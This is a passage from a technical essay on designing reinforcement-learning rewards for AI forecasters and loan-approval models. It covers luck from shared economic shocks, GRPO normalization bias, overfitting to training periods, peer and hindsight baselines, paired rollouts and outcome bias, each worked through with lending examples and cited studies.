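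The fault also appears with larger models and questions with several answers. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division and found that the division made the probabilities progressively worse during training, with either the Brier or the logarithmic score as the reward, while accuracy stayed about the same. They add that with several possible answers, the division can also flatten the forecast or move probability from one answer to another. Mantic also leaves out the division, so a developer who copies a recent forecasting system will probably avoid the problem, but one who uses the original GRPO formula will not.

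### Learning the period

A correctly implemented update can still fit the model too closely to the conditions of its training period. In the earlier borrower example, a model will learn to report 2% if it is trained only on ordinary years and 10% if it is trained only on a recession year.

Training in chronological order doesn't solve this, because recent events then count the most. Suppose each year of training moves the model's report halfway to that year's default rate. After a long run of ordinary years, the model reports 2%. A recession with a 10% default rate raises this to 6%, and the next three ordinary years bring it down to 4%, 3% and 2.5%. This pattern would be useful if recessions usually lasted for years. Otherwise, a lender relying on the model will turn away sound borrowers after a recession and charge too little for risk before the next one.

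Repeated training on the same events can make the problem worse. Turtel and colleagues found in 2025 that a second pass over old questions caused severe overfitting, because the model "learns the future". For example, a model that has learned who won an election can use that result to answer every related question.

But a second pass isn't always harmful. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL* is a training recipe that makes two passes over 1,024 questions and tests the model on events first observed on or after October 20, 2025. Its score is one minus the Brier score, so higher is better. Qwen3.8-27B started at 0.800, reached 0.826 after the first pass, dropped to 0.807 halfway through the second, and finished at 0.829. Bereket and Leskovec made 16 passes over their gene experiments and still got good calibration. This may be because the result of an experiment on one gene doesn't depend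 on the month's news, so it reveals less about the other results.

An artificial experiment shows how badly a model can fail when the period changes. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) gave a model tasks labelled with a year. The model began as a mixture of three behaviours, each of which was to answer tasks up to a cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refuse all later ones. Two rounds of training on newer tasks shifted the model first to the 2025 behaviour and then to the 2026 one. Accuracy on 2027 tasks stayed at 0%.

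The researchers built this failure into the experiment, since none of the three behaviours could answer a 2027 question, so the results don't show how often real models fail this way. They do show that regular updates on recent tasks can repeatedly fix the previous year's problem and still leave the model unprepared for the next year.

The published tests of forecasters can't rule out a milder version. Ye and colleagues' training period ended on February 28, 2026, and their test period began the next day. *Future-as-Label* left a similarly small gap. Testing on later events prevents the answers from leaking, but economic and political conditions rarely change overnight, so a model that had learned the conditions of its training months would probably still have done well.

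Mantic's test period fell inside its training period. The test questions were new to the model, but it had already received rewards for forecasts of other events from the same three months and the following six. The general models in the comparison lacked this advantage because their training data ended before the tournament began. Some of the 7-point gain may therefore come from knowledge of how 2025 turned out.

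*FutureWorld*'s training lasted eight days, which could all fall within one heat wave or one stock market rally. The trained models improved in most subject areas and did better on five consecutive days of a separate benchmark, so the gains probably didn't come from one lucky topic. These results don't show how long the gains last.

Part of the improvement comes from better default assumptions. When Ye and colleagues gave the trained and untrained models the questions without any news articles, the trained model was still better by 0.035, more than half its advantage when both had the same articles. It may have learned a general lesson, such as being less confident without evidence. It may also have learned how often certain kinds of events happened between August 2025 and February 2026, and those rates could be different in other years.

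A training method can also lose some of its benefits in a new setting. When Ye and colleagues used the OpenForecaster training method on GLM-4.5-Air, the Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on one benchmark but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on another covering the same three months. They suspect a difference in the task, because OpenForecaster trains on pre-collected articles and the trained model searched less than the original. A poor result on a new test therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has overfitted to a time period.

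### More questions or more periods

A model can report the wrong probability because of noise from single outcomes, bias from the division, or overfitting to one period. More data helps with only some of these problems.

The table shows what a model would output for the same borrowers, whose long-run PD is 3%, after enough training to settle. The margins are one standard deviation.

| Training data | Only the mean subtracted | Also divided by the standard deviation |
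|---|---|---|
| 100 loans from an ordinary year | 2%, give or take 1.4 points | Close to 0% |
| 10,000 loans from an ordinary year | 2%, give or take 0.1 | Close to 0% |
| 10,000 loans from a recession year | 10%, give or take 0.3 | Close to 0% |
| 10,000 loans spread over 50 independent years | 3%, give or take 0.4 | Close to 0% |

Training on more loans from the same year removes the noise, but it only makes the model more confident in that year's rate. Adding loans from other years corrects this slowly. No amount of data can correct the error from the division, because the formula itself has the wrong target.

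The 2025 study's results fit this pattern. When Turtel and colleagues added 100,000 generated questions to their original 10,000, the Brier score of a single forecast improved only from 0.197 to 0.195, which could easily be chance. If noise had been the main obstacle, a much larger dataset should have helped more. But the generated questions may have been less useful than the real ones, or the small model may have been unable to improve much further.

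A model can also be trained on many more questions than outcomes. The 1,200 market records behind *Forecasting with RL* expand to 5,232 questions but cover only 869 events. One football match becomes three questions, one for each team and one for a draw, and a few events produce more than 100. Ye and colleagues turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks by asking about each event on several dates. This improved the Brier score from 0.668 to 0.626, with the largest gains on forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. The model learned to forecast from less complete information, but the extra dates added no new outcomes, so one unlucky result now pushed several forecasts in the same wrong direction.

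A developer with data from several periods can choose how much weight to give each one. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes a method for estimating these weights. The latest period is usually the most relevant to the next one, but it often has the fewest observations. An overseer with data from only one period can't estimate these weights. Xu and colleagues list calibration under changing conditions among the open problems in forecasting research.

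More periods are hard to get. Lee and colleagues describe the end of a model's training data as a severe limit on usable questions, because the model may remember earlier outcomes. Ye and colleagues start their training questions four days after the public release of the model they trained. No training period in the earlier table is longer than 17 months, whereas the 2001 and 2009 peaks in defaults among B-rated companies were eight years apart.

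Lee and colleagues suggest using older events that the model remembers poorly. Old loan records only partly meet this condition. A model is unlikely to have memorized whether a particular bakery defaulted in 2009, but it will have learned that 2009 was a terrible year for borrowers. If it can tell the year from the application, it can predict the common shock from memory, and it will then be rewarded for hindsight rather than judgment. The developer could hide the date, but would also have to remove much of the economic news that a good loan officer should consider.

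## Removing the shared shock from the reward

A developer who can't get results from more periods can try to remove the shared shock from the results it already has. Methods for doing this range from the simplest, which needs only the results of other decision makers who faced the same conditions, to the most demanding, which needs a simulator in which the developer controls the random draws.

### Comparing results with those of peers

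Economists first studied this problem in employees' pay. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Bengt Holmström asked when an employer should make one worker's pay depend on another's results, a practice called relative performance evaluation. He argued that competition has no value in itself and that the comparison helps only when the workers share some of their uncertainty. The employer can then use a colleague's results to infer what conditions were like and judge the worker's effort more accurately. If chance affects each worker separately, the colleague's results contain no information about this worker's effort, and tying pay to them only adds risk.

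The gain can be very large. In the earlier example, the shared part of household returns has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and the individual part has a standard deviation of 30. If two lenders each average 10,000 such returns from the same year, each average has a standard deviation of 10.0 points, but the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of only 0.4 points.

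A small peer group can add more noise than it removes. Subtracting one household's return from another's raises the standard deviation from 31.6 to 42.4 points, because the difference contains two households' separate luck. With $n$ peer results, the fraction of their average that leaves the least noise is

$$b = \frac{\sigma_\nu^2}{\sigma_\nu^2 + \sigma_\epsilon^2/n}$$

This is 10% for a single peer and 92% for a hundred.

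Lending poses a further difficulty because a loan officer has to decide whether to make a loan at all. In the earlier example, loans like the bakery's earned an average of −280 in a recession year and +476 over the whole cycle. If the overseer subtracts the peers' −280 from each approval, approvals average zero, the same as refusals, so the model has no reason to approve good loans. The overseer should subtract only the surprise, which is the recession-year average minus the whole-cycle average, or −280 − 476 = −756. The reward is then +1,556 for a repaid loan and −9,244 for a default. With one borrower in ten defaulting, approvals average +476, and refusals stay at zero.

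This correction works because it changes only the reward for approving. If the overseer had added 756 to both rewards, approval would still have scored 280 lower than refusal. For the same reason, subtracting a prediction market's Brier score from every rollout on a question has no effect in GRPO, which already removes anything the rollouts have in common. *Trade-R1* rewards returns in excess of a market index, which does distinguish holding shares from holding cash.

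To calculate the surprise, though, the overseer has to know the +476, which depends on how often recessions happen. The overseer can't learn that frequency from peers, which can only show how bad this year was.

Even when a benchmark is easy to get, the people setting rewards may not use it. In *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?* (2001), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan first studied the 51 largest American oil companies between 1977 and 1994. The world oil price strongly affects these companies' profits, and no single chief executive controls it. Bertrand and Mullainathan estimated the part of each company's performance that the oil price could predict, then measured how pay responded to that part alone. A 1% rise in shareholders' wealth raised the chief executive's pay by about 0.38% in general, and by about 0.35% when the oil price caused the rise. The second estimate is much less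 precise, but they reached the same conclusion in a broader sample of large companies, using exchange rates and average industry results as measures of luck.

Paying executives for luck may be reasonable, since rival companies may offer them more when oil is expensive and a board may have to match those offers. But Bertrand and Mullainathan also found that better-governed companies paid less for luck. An additional large shareholder on the board reduced pay for luck by roughly a quarter to a third. This fits the view that executives under weak oversight influence their own pay. An AI developer that picks the benchmark for its own model has a similar opportunity.

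Xu and colleagues warn that thin trading, herding and participants' mistakes can distort market prices, which Levy preferred to actual results as a reward.

### Replacing the result with an average of past cases

The next method needs a long record of similar cases, and researchers have tried it on American football. A game has much the same structure as a year of loans. A forecaster can estimate a team's chance of winning after each of dozens of plays, but the game has only one result, so a lucky bounce in the last minute can change the grade of every forecast.

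Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to state the probability that the team with the ball would win. They first rewarded each forecast by its Brier score against the actual result. This failed partly because a single result is a noisy target, so the updates pulled the model towards whichever team happened to win. The updates also damaged the reasoning the model wrote before each forecast, until its arguments no longer made sense. Xu and colleagues warn that rewards based on a single result can favour reasoning that explains the result over reasoning that the evidence supported at the time.

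To remove the noise, Singh and colleagues replaced the result with the rate at which teams had won from similar situations in past games. Suppose the true chance of winning is 70%, and two rollouts forecast 60% and 70%. When they are scored against the actual result, the better forecast has an advantage of +0.035 if the team wins and −0.065 if it loses. The advantage averages +0.005, but its standard deviation is about nine times as large. If the forecasts are scored against a past win rate of 70% instead, the advantage is +0.005 every time.

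Two versions of the training protected the model's reasoning from the update. In one, the model gave a probability without any reasoning. In the other, it reasoned first, but a mask excluded the reasoning from the update, so training adjusted only how the model turned its reasoning into a probability.

The version without reasoning became as well calibrated as the betting market, and better calibrated than a frontier model not trained on the task. On the Brier score, however, the trained model, the frontier model and a simple table-based estimator tied. The market scored slightly better, which Singh and colleagues attribute to live information about the game that the others didn't have.

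The tie with the table-based estimator points to the method's main weakness, which is that a model rewarded for matching past averages learns, at best, what those averages contain. Suppose bakeries with steady sales default 3% of the time, but this one is about to lose its largest customer and has a real PD of 15%. A loan officer that notices the problem and reports 15% gets a reward of −0.0144, while one that misses it and reports 3% gets zero, the maximum. If realized outcomes set the reward, the better report would earn more on average, though the rewards would be noisier. The developer could also match cases on whether the borrower is about to lose a large customer, but each added criterion leaves fewer past cases to average.

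The past averages are uncertain too. In *Exploring the Difficulty of Estimating Win Probability*, Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2024) studied how accurately anyone can estimate these averages from football records. One large dataset covers 229,635 plays from 4,101 games over 16 years. They invented a simplified game in which the ball moves one step left or right at random, so they could calculate the true chance of winning at any moment. They trained a standard machine-learning model on simulated games and compared its estimates with the true chances.

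Because the plays in one game share a result, the simulated record contained only half as much information as independent data of the same size. The error bars had to be 6.3 percentage points wide on average to contain the true probability 90% of the time. Using every play was still much better than keeping one play from each game, since the extra plays show how the chance of winning varies with the score and the time left.

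Default records provide only one observation of the economy per year, whereas football provides thousands of separate games. The yearly default rate for B-rated companies has a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points. Even if the years were independent, the standard error would be about 1 point for a ten-year average and about 0.5 points for the full 44-year average. An error of 1 point is large relative to the long-run default rate of 2.9%. If the ten years happened to be calm, the model would learn to underestimate the risk consistently, because this reward has no noise from which to detect that anything is missing.

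### Baselines that use hindsight

A developer who knows what the shock was can include it in the baseline. Baselines normally use only what was known before the model acted, because anything the action affects could bias the update. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, showed that later information doesn't bias the update if it is independent of the action, given the state in which the model acted.

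In their example, a girl called Alice joins a soccer game with strangers. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan is excellent and wins them the game. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, an ordinary baseline is about zero, since Alice had no reason to expect one result over the other. The win therefore reinforces everything she did, including her mistakes. A baseline that accounts for Megan's skill is close to +1, which leaves almost nothing to reinforce. The baseline can fairly include Megan's skill because Alice's play didn't cause it.

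In symbols, the advantage of an action is

$$G - V(X, \Phi)$$

where $G$ is the total reward that followed, $X$ is the situation in which the agent acted, $\Phi$ is the information from hindsight, and $V$ is the average reward given both. If $\Phi$ is independent of the action once $X$ is known, the update still points in the right direction on average, and the advantage varies no more than it does with an ordinary baseline.

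If $\Phi$ carries information about the action, the baseline absorbs some of the action's effect. In the extreme case, the baseline predicts the reward perfectly, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing. Mesnard and colleagues compare this to "learned helplessness", since the agent treats everything as chance. To prevent it, they train one network to summarize the whole episode and another to predict the action from the summary. They penalize the first network whenever its summary helps the second.

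One test of the hindsight method used a simple task in which the agent tries to match a number and random noise disturbs its reward. As the noise grew, ordinary training performed much worse, while the hindsight method's performance barely changed. With very little noise, the hindsight method did worse than ordinary training, because its summaries still contained some information about the action and the method therefore counted part of the agent's success as luck.

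In a harder test, an agent had to pick up a key in one room, collect apples in a second, and open a door in a third for a reward of 1. The apples in each episode were worth either 1 or 10 apiece, so their value swamped the reward for opening the door. A standard method took about 3 billion steps to learn to open the door 80% of the time. The hindsight method quickly and consistently learned to open it.

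For a lender, the obvious choice of $\Phi$ is whether a recession came. Suppose the model currently approves half of all borrowers like the bakery. Approvals earn +584 on average in an ordinary year and −280 in a recession. The ordinary baseline is +238 every year, while the hindsight baseline is +292 in ordinary years and −140 in recessions.

| Average advantage | Approve, ordinary year | Refuse, ordinary year | Approve, recession | Refuse, recession |
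|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline | +346 | −238 | −518 | −238 |
| Hindsight baseline | +292 | −292 | −140 | +140 |

With the ordinary baseline, a recession discourages whatever the model did. The hindsight baseline removes this effect, but approval still comes out 280 worse than refusal in the recession. The average recession-year update therefore pushes the model towards refusing by the same amount with either baseline. The hindsight baseline reduces the number of loans a developer needs for a reliable update, but the model still learns the wrong lesson from a single bad year.

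Isolating the effect of the decision would avoid this. Pan and Schölkopf treat the environment as a second player, called nature, whose moves also change the expected reward. The bakery's result of −10,000 then splits as follows:

| Part of the result | Amount |
|---|---|
| Average for this situation, before the decision | +238 |
| Effect of approving the loan | +238 |
| Nature's first move: a recession begins | −756 |
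| Nature's second move: this bakery defaults | −9,720 |
| Total | −10,000 |

A developer who rewarded only the second line would reinforce the approval, even though the loan failed. But the −756 is the same surprise as before, so the developer again needs to know how often recessions happen. Pan and Schölkopf's method estimates such probabilities from data. If the data contain no recessions, or only recessions, the split will be wrong.

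A more recent method assigns credit to each action in a sequence. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) gives a small example in which an agent's first action leads to one of two branches. On the first branch, the agent's last action determines whether it gets the reward. On the second, a coin toss determines the reward, so the last action has no effect. A good method should give the last action no credit on the second branch, even when the agent wins the toss.

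Li and colleagues replace some of the agent's actions with ones it might typically have taken, simulate what would have followed, and compare the simulated result with the actual one. They repeat this for different combinations of actions and credit each action with its average contribution, which game theorists call its Shapley value.

Suppose a lender loses $10,000 after making two unusual choices, approving a loan to a risky builder and not asking for collateral. Refusing the loan would have avoided the whole loss, and asking for collateral would have saved $6,000. If we correct the approval first, it accounts for the full $10,000. If we correct the missing collateral first, it accounts for $6,000 and the approval for the remaining $4,000. Averaging the two orders attributes $7,000 to the approval and $3,000 to the missing collateral.

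This calculation holds the recession and the builder's default fixed, but Li and colleagues' simulations redraw the environment's later chance events when replacing an action changes the situation. A recession that begins after the loan would be present in the actual result and usually absent from the simulated alternative, so the reward would count part of the recession's losses against the lender's decision. A developer could avoid this by drawing the whole course of the economy at the start of the episode, because the method doesn't redraw what is set then. But the agent in their method sees the full state before acting, and that state would include the coming recession.

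On two benchmarks, the method learned with less data than earlier methods, including that of Mesnard and colleagues, and some of the earlier methods never converged. However, the test environments were small and artificial, and none resembled a loan market.

### Giving every rollout the same luck

A simulator normally gives each rollout its own random draw, so one simulated lender may get a recession while another gets a boom. The developer can instead use the same draw for every rollout in a group and change it between groups. For the lenders with PDs of 2% and 4%, this would remove the 29% chance of ranking them in the wrong order, provided their portfolios were very large and equally exposed to the economy.

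Pairing is useful for agents that act in a simulated world. It adds nothing when a model forecasts real events, because the model's rollouts already share the outcome. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) works out what pairing achieves and tests it.

The analysis divides the variance in reward into a part $\sigma_{\text{env}}^2$ that the environment's random draw explains and a remainder $\sigma_{\text{pol}}^2$. The luck share is the first part as a fraction of the total:

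$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma_{\text{env}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{env}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{pol}}^2}$$

The remainder isn't pure skill, because it includes cases where one rollout handles a problem that another rollout doesn't. The difference between two rollouts' rewards has variance $2(\sigma_{\text{env}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{pol}}^2)$ with separate draws. With a shared draw, the environment's part cancels, leaving $2\sigma_{\text{pol}}^2$. At a luck share of 0.4, pairing cuts the variance of the comparison by 40%, and a developer using separate draws would need about 1.7 times as many comparisons to get the same precision.

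Pairing, however, makes an estimate of the model's overall performance less precise. By the effective sample size formula, eight paired rollouts with a luck share of 0.4 provide only as much information about the average reward as roughly two independent ones. A developer might reasonably pair rollouts during training and use separate draws for testing.

Sakib trained a 2-billion-parameter model to handle customer requests in a simulated back office with thirteen tools for tasks such as cancelling orders and issuing refunds. In one condition, a quarter of tool calls went wrong, for example by failing or returning outdated information. In the other, the grader marked 10% of correct results as failures. Each condition had three training runs with paired draws and three with separate draws, and every run used groups of eight rollouts.

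Sakib attached each random draw to a specific event, such as the second attempt to look up a particular order, so any rollout that made that attempt got the same draw. Giving each rollout the same list of faults wouldn't have been enough, because agents that take different actions don't meet the same events in the same sequence.

Separate grading errors can mislead an update by giving equally good rollouts different rewards. If all eight rollouts in a group are correct, separate errors make their rewards differ 57% of the time. When there is one error, the original GRPO formula gives the misgraded rollout an advantage of −2.47 and each of the others +0.35, although all eight were correct. In training, rewards differed in 55.8% of the all-correct groups with separate draws and in none of the paired groups, where an error affected either all the rollouts or none.

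### Less noisy comparisons and noisier updates

A less noisy comparison of rewards doesn't guarantee a less noisy gradient. Sakib gives a counterexample in which a model picks between two actions with equal probability, only one of them correct. The group has eight rollouts, and the grader misses 10% of correct answers. Pairing reduces the variance of the reward differences from 0.495 to 0.450, but the variance of the gradient more than doubles, from 0.0026 to 0.0058.

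This happens because the task is so simple that, without grading errors, nearly every group would produce the same correct update. Separate errors weaken each group's update a little. A shared error eliminates the update from one group in ten and leaves the others unchanged, which makes the updates vary more than separate errors do. A simulated depression in which every loan fails could have the same effect on a group of lenders.

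In the back-office experiment, pairing made the updates less noisy. Sakib measured them at eight points during training and found that their variance was 21% to 30% lower with grading errors and 40% to 63% lower with tool faults. These figures are for updates that subtract only the group mean. When the standard deviation and other adjustments were included, pairing slightly increased the variance in one of the sixteen comparisons.

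The effect on learning was less clear. Before most of the runs, Sakib registered a criterion for success based on the success rate averaged over training. Pairing had to raise this average in all three pairs of runs, with a mean increase of at least 0.03.

| Condition and measure | Paired draws | Separate draws | Difference in each pair of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool faults, average during training | 0.629 | 0.592 | +0.054, −0.002, +0.059 |
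| Tool faults, final success | 66.8% | 61.8% | +4.0, +1.0, +10.2 points |
| Grading errors, average during training | 0.864 | 0.862 | +0.001, +0.020, −0.013 |
| Grading errors, final success | 89.4% | 88.0% | +0.3, +2.7, +1.2 points |

With tool faults, pairing raised final success by 5.1 points before rounding, and all three pairs improved. But it missed the registered criterion because one pair got very slightly worse during training. That pair included one of the training runs in which Sakib had measured much less noisy updates, so lower variance didn't reliably speed up learning even there. With grading errors, pairing missed the criterion by a wide margin.

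Three pairs of runs are too few to establish whether pairing speeds up learning. When Sakib repeated one of the grading-error runs on different hardware, its average rose from 0.852 to 0.902, a bigger change than pairing produced in either condition. The 5.1-point gain is encouraging evidence for pairing with tool faults, but not strong evidence that pairing speeds up learning in general. Tool faults had a luck share of 0.33 to 0.38 at the start of training and 0.44 to 0.53 at the end.

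Pairing also reduces the variety of conditions in each batch. Sakib's batches had 24 groups of eight, so pairing cut the number of separate draws from 192 to 24. If one draw in eight were a recession, a batch of 24 would contain none about 4% of the time, and the number of recessions would vary a lot from batch to batch. The shared shock would cancel within each group but still make batches differ from one another. Using more groups with fewer rollouts in each would reduce this variation.

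None of this is possible with real outcomes. A developer can't rerun 2009 with different loan approvals, and a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A simulator has to fill those gaps with assumptions about how borrowers behave and how often years like 2009 occur, and a model trained in it learns those assumptions too.

### Peers that make the same mistake

A relative reward can't penalize an error that the whole comparison group shares. In 2004 and 2005, US subprime lenders loosened their standards together. A lender that loosened at the same pace would have matched its peers in both the boom and the crash, so a reward relative to those peers would never have penalized it. The problem would be worse if many banks used the same AI loan officer. Each copy would be compared with other copies of itself, and subtracting the group's average would remove their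 shared error along with the shared shock.

Peers can also face a different shock from the lender being judged. In 2002, corporate default rates fell in the United States and rose sharply in emerging markets, so a worldwide benchmark would have made ordinary American lending look skilful. A narrower peer group matches the lender's conditions more closely, but it has fewer members, so their individual luck averages out less. Its members are also more likely to have made the same choices.

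### Exposure as a choice

A lender's decisions affect how much it loses in a recession, even though it doesn't control when one comes. If the overseer removes the whole effect of the shock from the reward, the reward no longer reflects how those decisions changed the recession losses.

Take two lenders that go through the same recession. The first spreads its loans across many industries, and its borrowers default at 2% in ordinary years and 6% in a recession. The second concentrates on property developers, who default at only 1% in ordinary years but at 20% in a recession, when property prices collapse. With recessions in one year out of eight and the usual rewards of +800 and −10,000, these are the average rewards per loan:

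| Reward | Lender | Ordinary year | Recession | Average over the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | Spread out | +584 | +152 | +530 |
| Unadjusted | Property | +692 | −1,360 | +436 |
| Minus lenders in the same line of business | Spread out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minus lenders in the same line of business | Property | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minus the spread-out lenders' average | Spread out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
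| Minus the spread-out lenders' average | Property | +108 | −1,512 | −95 |

Over the cycle, concentrating on property costs $95 a loan. Comparing the lender with other property lenders hides this cost completely, because they all suffer the same losses. The lender could truthfully say that it did as well as any of them.

Subtracting only the surprise can be even more misleading if the overseer's records are too short to include a crash. The overseer would then expect property loans to earn +692, treat the fall to −1,360 as bad luck, and adjust the reward back up to +692. The property lender would outscore the other lender every year, including the year of the crash.

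Comparing both lenders with one benchmark that neither chose keeps the blame for the concentration in the reward. The hindsight baseline also does this if it meets the condition set by Mesnard and colleagues. The baseline can include property prices, because a single lender doesn't control them, but not the lender's own property losses, because they reveal what it chose to do.

The right benchmark depends on what the AI was free to decide. If a bank tells an AI to assess only property loans, the bank chose the exposure to property, so the AI's results should be compared with those of other property lenders. If the AI decides how much to lend to each industry, its reward should depend on how that mix performs.

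Even a good benchmark can't show whether concentrating on property was reasonable. The property lender outperforms the diversified lenders in seven years out of eight, so an overseer with data from only a few ordinary years would reward the concentration, and one with data from only the recession would punish it far too heavily. If recessions came less than once in 15 years, instead of once in eight, concentrating on property would have been more profitable than diversifying. The recession would have done the same damage, so the lender's losses that year can't show whether it had good reason to think a recession unlikely.

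## Judging a decision by what was known at the time

An ex ante grader has to reconstruct the lender's situation on the day of the decision: what it knew, what it could have found out at reasonable cost, what options it had, how likely each result was, and how much was at stake.

### Grading one loan file

Take the loan to the bakery, which defaulted after a recession began. The grader's notes might look like this:

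| What to reconstruct | The bakery's file |
|---|---|
| Facts available | Bank statements showing steady sales and little debt |
| Facts obtainable at reasonable cost | Whether the bakery's largest customer was about to leave |
| Options | Approve, refuse, or approve with collateral |
| Probabilities | A 2% chance of default in an ordinary year and 10% in a recession year, with recessions in one year out of eight |
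| Stakes | +$800 if the bakery repays, −$10,000 if it defaults, 0 if the lender refuses |

These probabilities give a PD of 3%, so approving the loan was worth $476 on average. The PD reaches the break-even point of 7.4% only if the chance of a recession is about 68%, so the grader doesn't need to know the exact chance to see that approval was better than refusal. Approval was reasonable unless the loan officer had strong evidence that a recession was coming.

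Facts the loan officer didn't have but could have obtained are harder to account for. Suppose one bakery in twenty is about to lose its largest customer, which raises its probability of default to 15%. Approving such a loan loses $820 on average. A phone call that reliably revealed the problem would save the lender $820 one time in twenty, or $41 per application. So whether or not the bakery later defaulted, the loan officer should have made the call if it cost $20, but should not have made a $200 site visit if that was the only way to find out.

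Hindsight makes it much easier to identify the fact that mattered. In *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026), a study of medical diagnosis, language models were right 73.5% of the time when they picked their evidence after seeing the whole case, but 33.1% of the time when they picked the same amount in advance. A grader who knows that the bakery lost its customer may think the call was an obvious step and forget the other calls that would have seemed just as useful that day.

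The grader also has to compare approval with options other than refusal. If collateral would have recovered $6,000 after a default, approving with collateral was worth $656, before accounting for legal costs and the risk that the bakery would borrow elsewhere. The lender gave up at most $180 by not asking for collateral and $21 by skipping a $20 call. The approval therefore deserves a good mark with some deductions, even though the lender lost $10,000.

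### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

Knowing the result can distort this grade in two ways. Hindsight bias makes the result seem more predictable than it was, so a grader might decide after the default that the bakery's PD had been 15% all along. Outcome bias affects the grade directly. A grader might accept that the PD was 3% and still mark the approval down because the bakery defaulted.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975. He told people how a situation had ended and asked how probable they would have thought that ending was if they hadn't known it. They gave higher probabilities than people who hadn't been told the ending.

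To isolate outcome bias, Baron and Hershey told participants the probabilities in most of their experiments. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. Participants rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

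| Experiment | Participants | Decisions | Effect of a better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical | +0.70 on a scale from −3 to 3 |
| 2 | 41 | Medical | +3.5 to +5.0 on a scale from −30 to 30 |
| 3 | 40 | Gambles on a fair roulette wheel | +9.9 on the same scale |
| 4 | 29 | Medical | +2.9 on the same scale |
| 5 | 111 | Card draws | More willingness to let the same person decide again |

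The roulette gambles are the cleanest test because nobody could have had extra information about a fair wheel. One man chose an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200. Participants rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also marked people down by an average of 5.0 points for declining a gamble that would have paid off. A loan officer who refuses a risky applicant could likewise get a worse mark if the applicant later prospers.

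In the fifth experiment, outcome bias led people to favour the worse decision maker. A fellow student drew a card from a mystery deck with an unknown share of red cards, then switched to an ordinary deck, which was half red, for a second draw. A red card won $20. Switching was a mistake if the first card was red, because that was evidence of more red cards in the mystery deck, but sensible if it was black. Yet when the student won both draws, and so had been wrong to switch, 13 participants became more willing to let the student decide for them and one became less willing. When the student lost both, and so had been right to switch, three became more willing and 12 less willing.

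People who believed that outcomes shouldn't count were still influenced by them. In the first experiment, seven of the eight participants Baron and Hershey asked said that outcomes should play no part, but those seven still rated decisions higher when they turned out well. Four of the eight thought they had ignored the outcomes, yet all four had given successful decisions better marks on average. The fourth experiment excluded anyone who said that outcomes should count, and the bias remained.

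*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023), a preregistered replication with 692 participants, used the bypass case and showed each person only one ending. It found a larger effect than the original study, measured in standard deviations of the ratings.

| Who decided | Rating after success | Rating after failure | Effect in 2023 | Effect in 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
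| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 | 0.53 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.21 |

Part of the increase probably comes from the design. In 1988 each participant rated both endings, and many remembered their first rating and repeated it. The two groups also had different views about whether outcomes should count. Only 44 of the replication's participants said outcomes should not count, so most were judging by a standard they openly held. Among those 44, the effect was still 0.64, though with so few people the true figure could be from about 0.2 to 1.1.

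### When an outcome is fair evidence

In these experiments, people's judgments of a decision were affected by outcomes that added no information about it. Overseers often know less about a decision than Baron and Hershey's participants did. If the loan officer left no notes, a default is legitimate evidence about how carefully the officer checked the borrower.

Suppose half of the approvals are careful, with a PD of 3%, and half are careless, with a PD of 20%. The grader can't tell which kind a given loan was. If $p_1$ is the default rate of careful loans and $p_2$ that of careless ones, Bayes' rule gives

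$$P(\text{careless} \mid \text{default}) = \frac{0.5\,p_2}{0.5\,p_1 + 0.5\,p_2} = \frac{0.20}{0.03 + 0.20} = 87\%$$

A single default therefore raises the chance that the approval was careless from 50% to 87%. A repayment lowers it only from 50% to 45%, because most carelessly approved loans also get repaid.

A common shock, such as a flood that closes every business in part of a town, can also ruin borrowers however sound they were. If it ruins 10% of borrowers, careful loans default at 12.7% and careless ones at 28%.

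| Share of borrowers the shock ruins | Careful loans that default | Careless loans that default | Chance that a defaulted loan was careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 20% | 87% |
| 10% | 12.7% | 28% | 69% |
| 30% | 32.1% | 44% | 58% |
| 50% | 51.5% | 60% | 54% |
| 90% | 90.3% | 92% | 50% |

As the shock explains more of the defaults, the grader can learn less about the decision from a default, and in the last row the grader can learn almost nothing.

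A recession usually weakens the evidence less than a flood, because it hits weak borrowers harder. Palmer estimated that a 10% fall in house prices raises the default rate by 50%. That would take careful loans from 3% to 4.5% and careless ones from 20% to 30%. The ratio between them would not change, so a default would still mean an 87% chance that the loan was careless. The one-factor model, with a $\rho$ of 0.15, falls between these cases. In that model, a default means a 90% chance of carelessness in a year with $Z = 0$ and 80% in a year with $Z = -2$. An overseer therefore needs to know whether the shock hit sound and unsound borrowers alike before discounting a default.

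The calculation also shows when to ignore the outcome completely. If the file contains everything the loan officer knew and gives a 3% probability of default, the grader already knows that the approval was careful, and a default can't change that. Most real files are only partly complete. An AI's written reasoning may leave out the consideration that decided the case, and the outcome is then still some evidence of what is missing.

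### Outcome bias in AI graders

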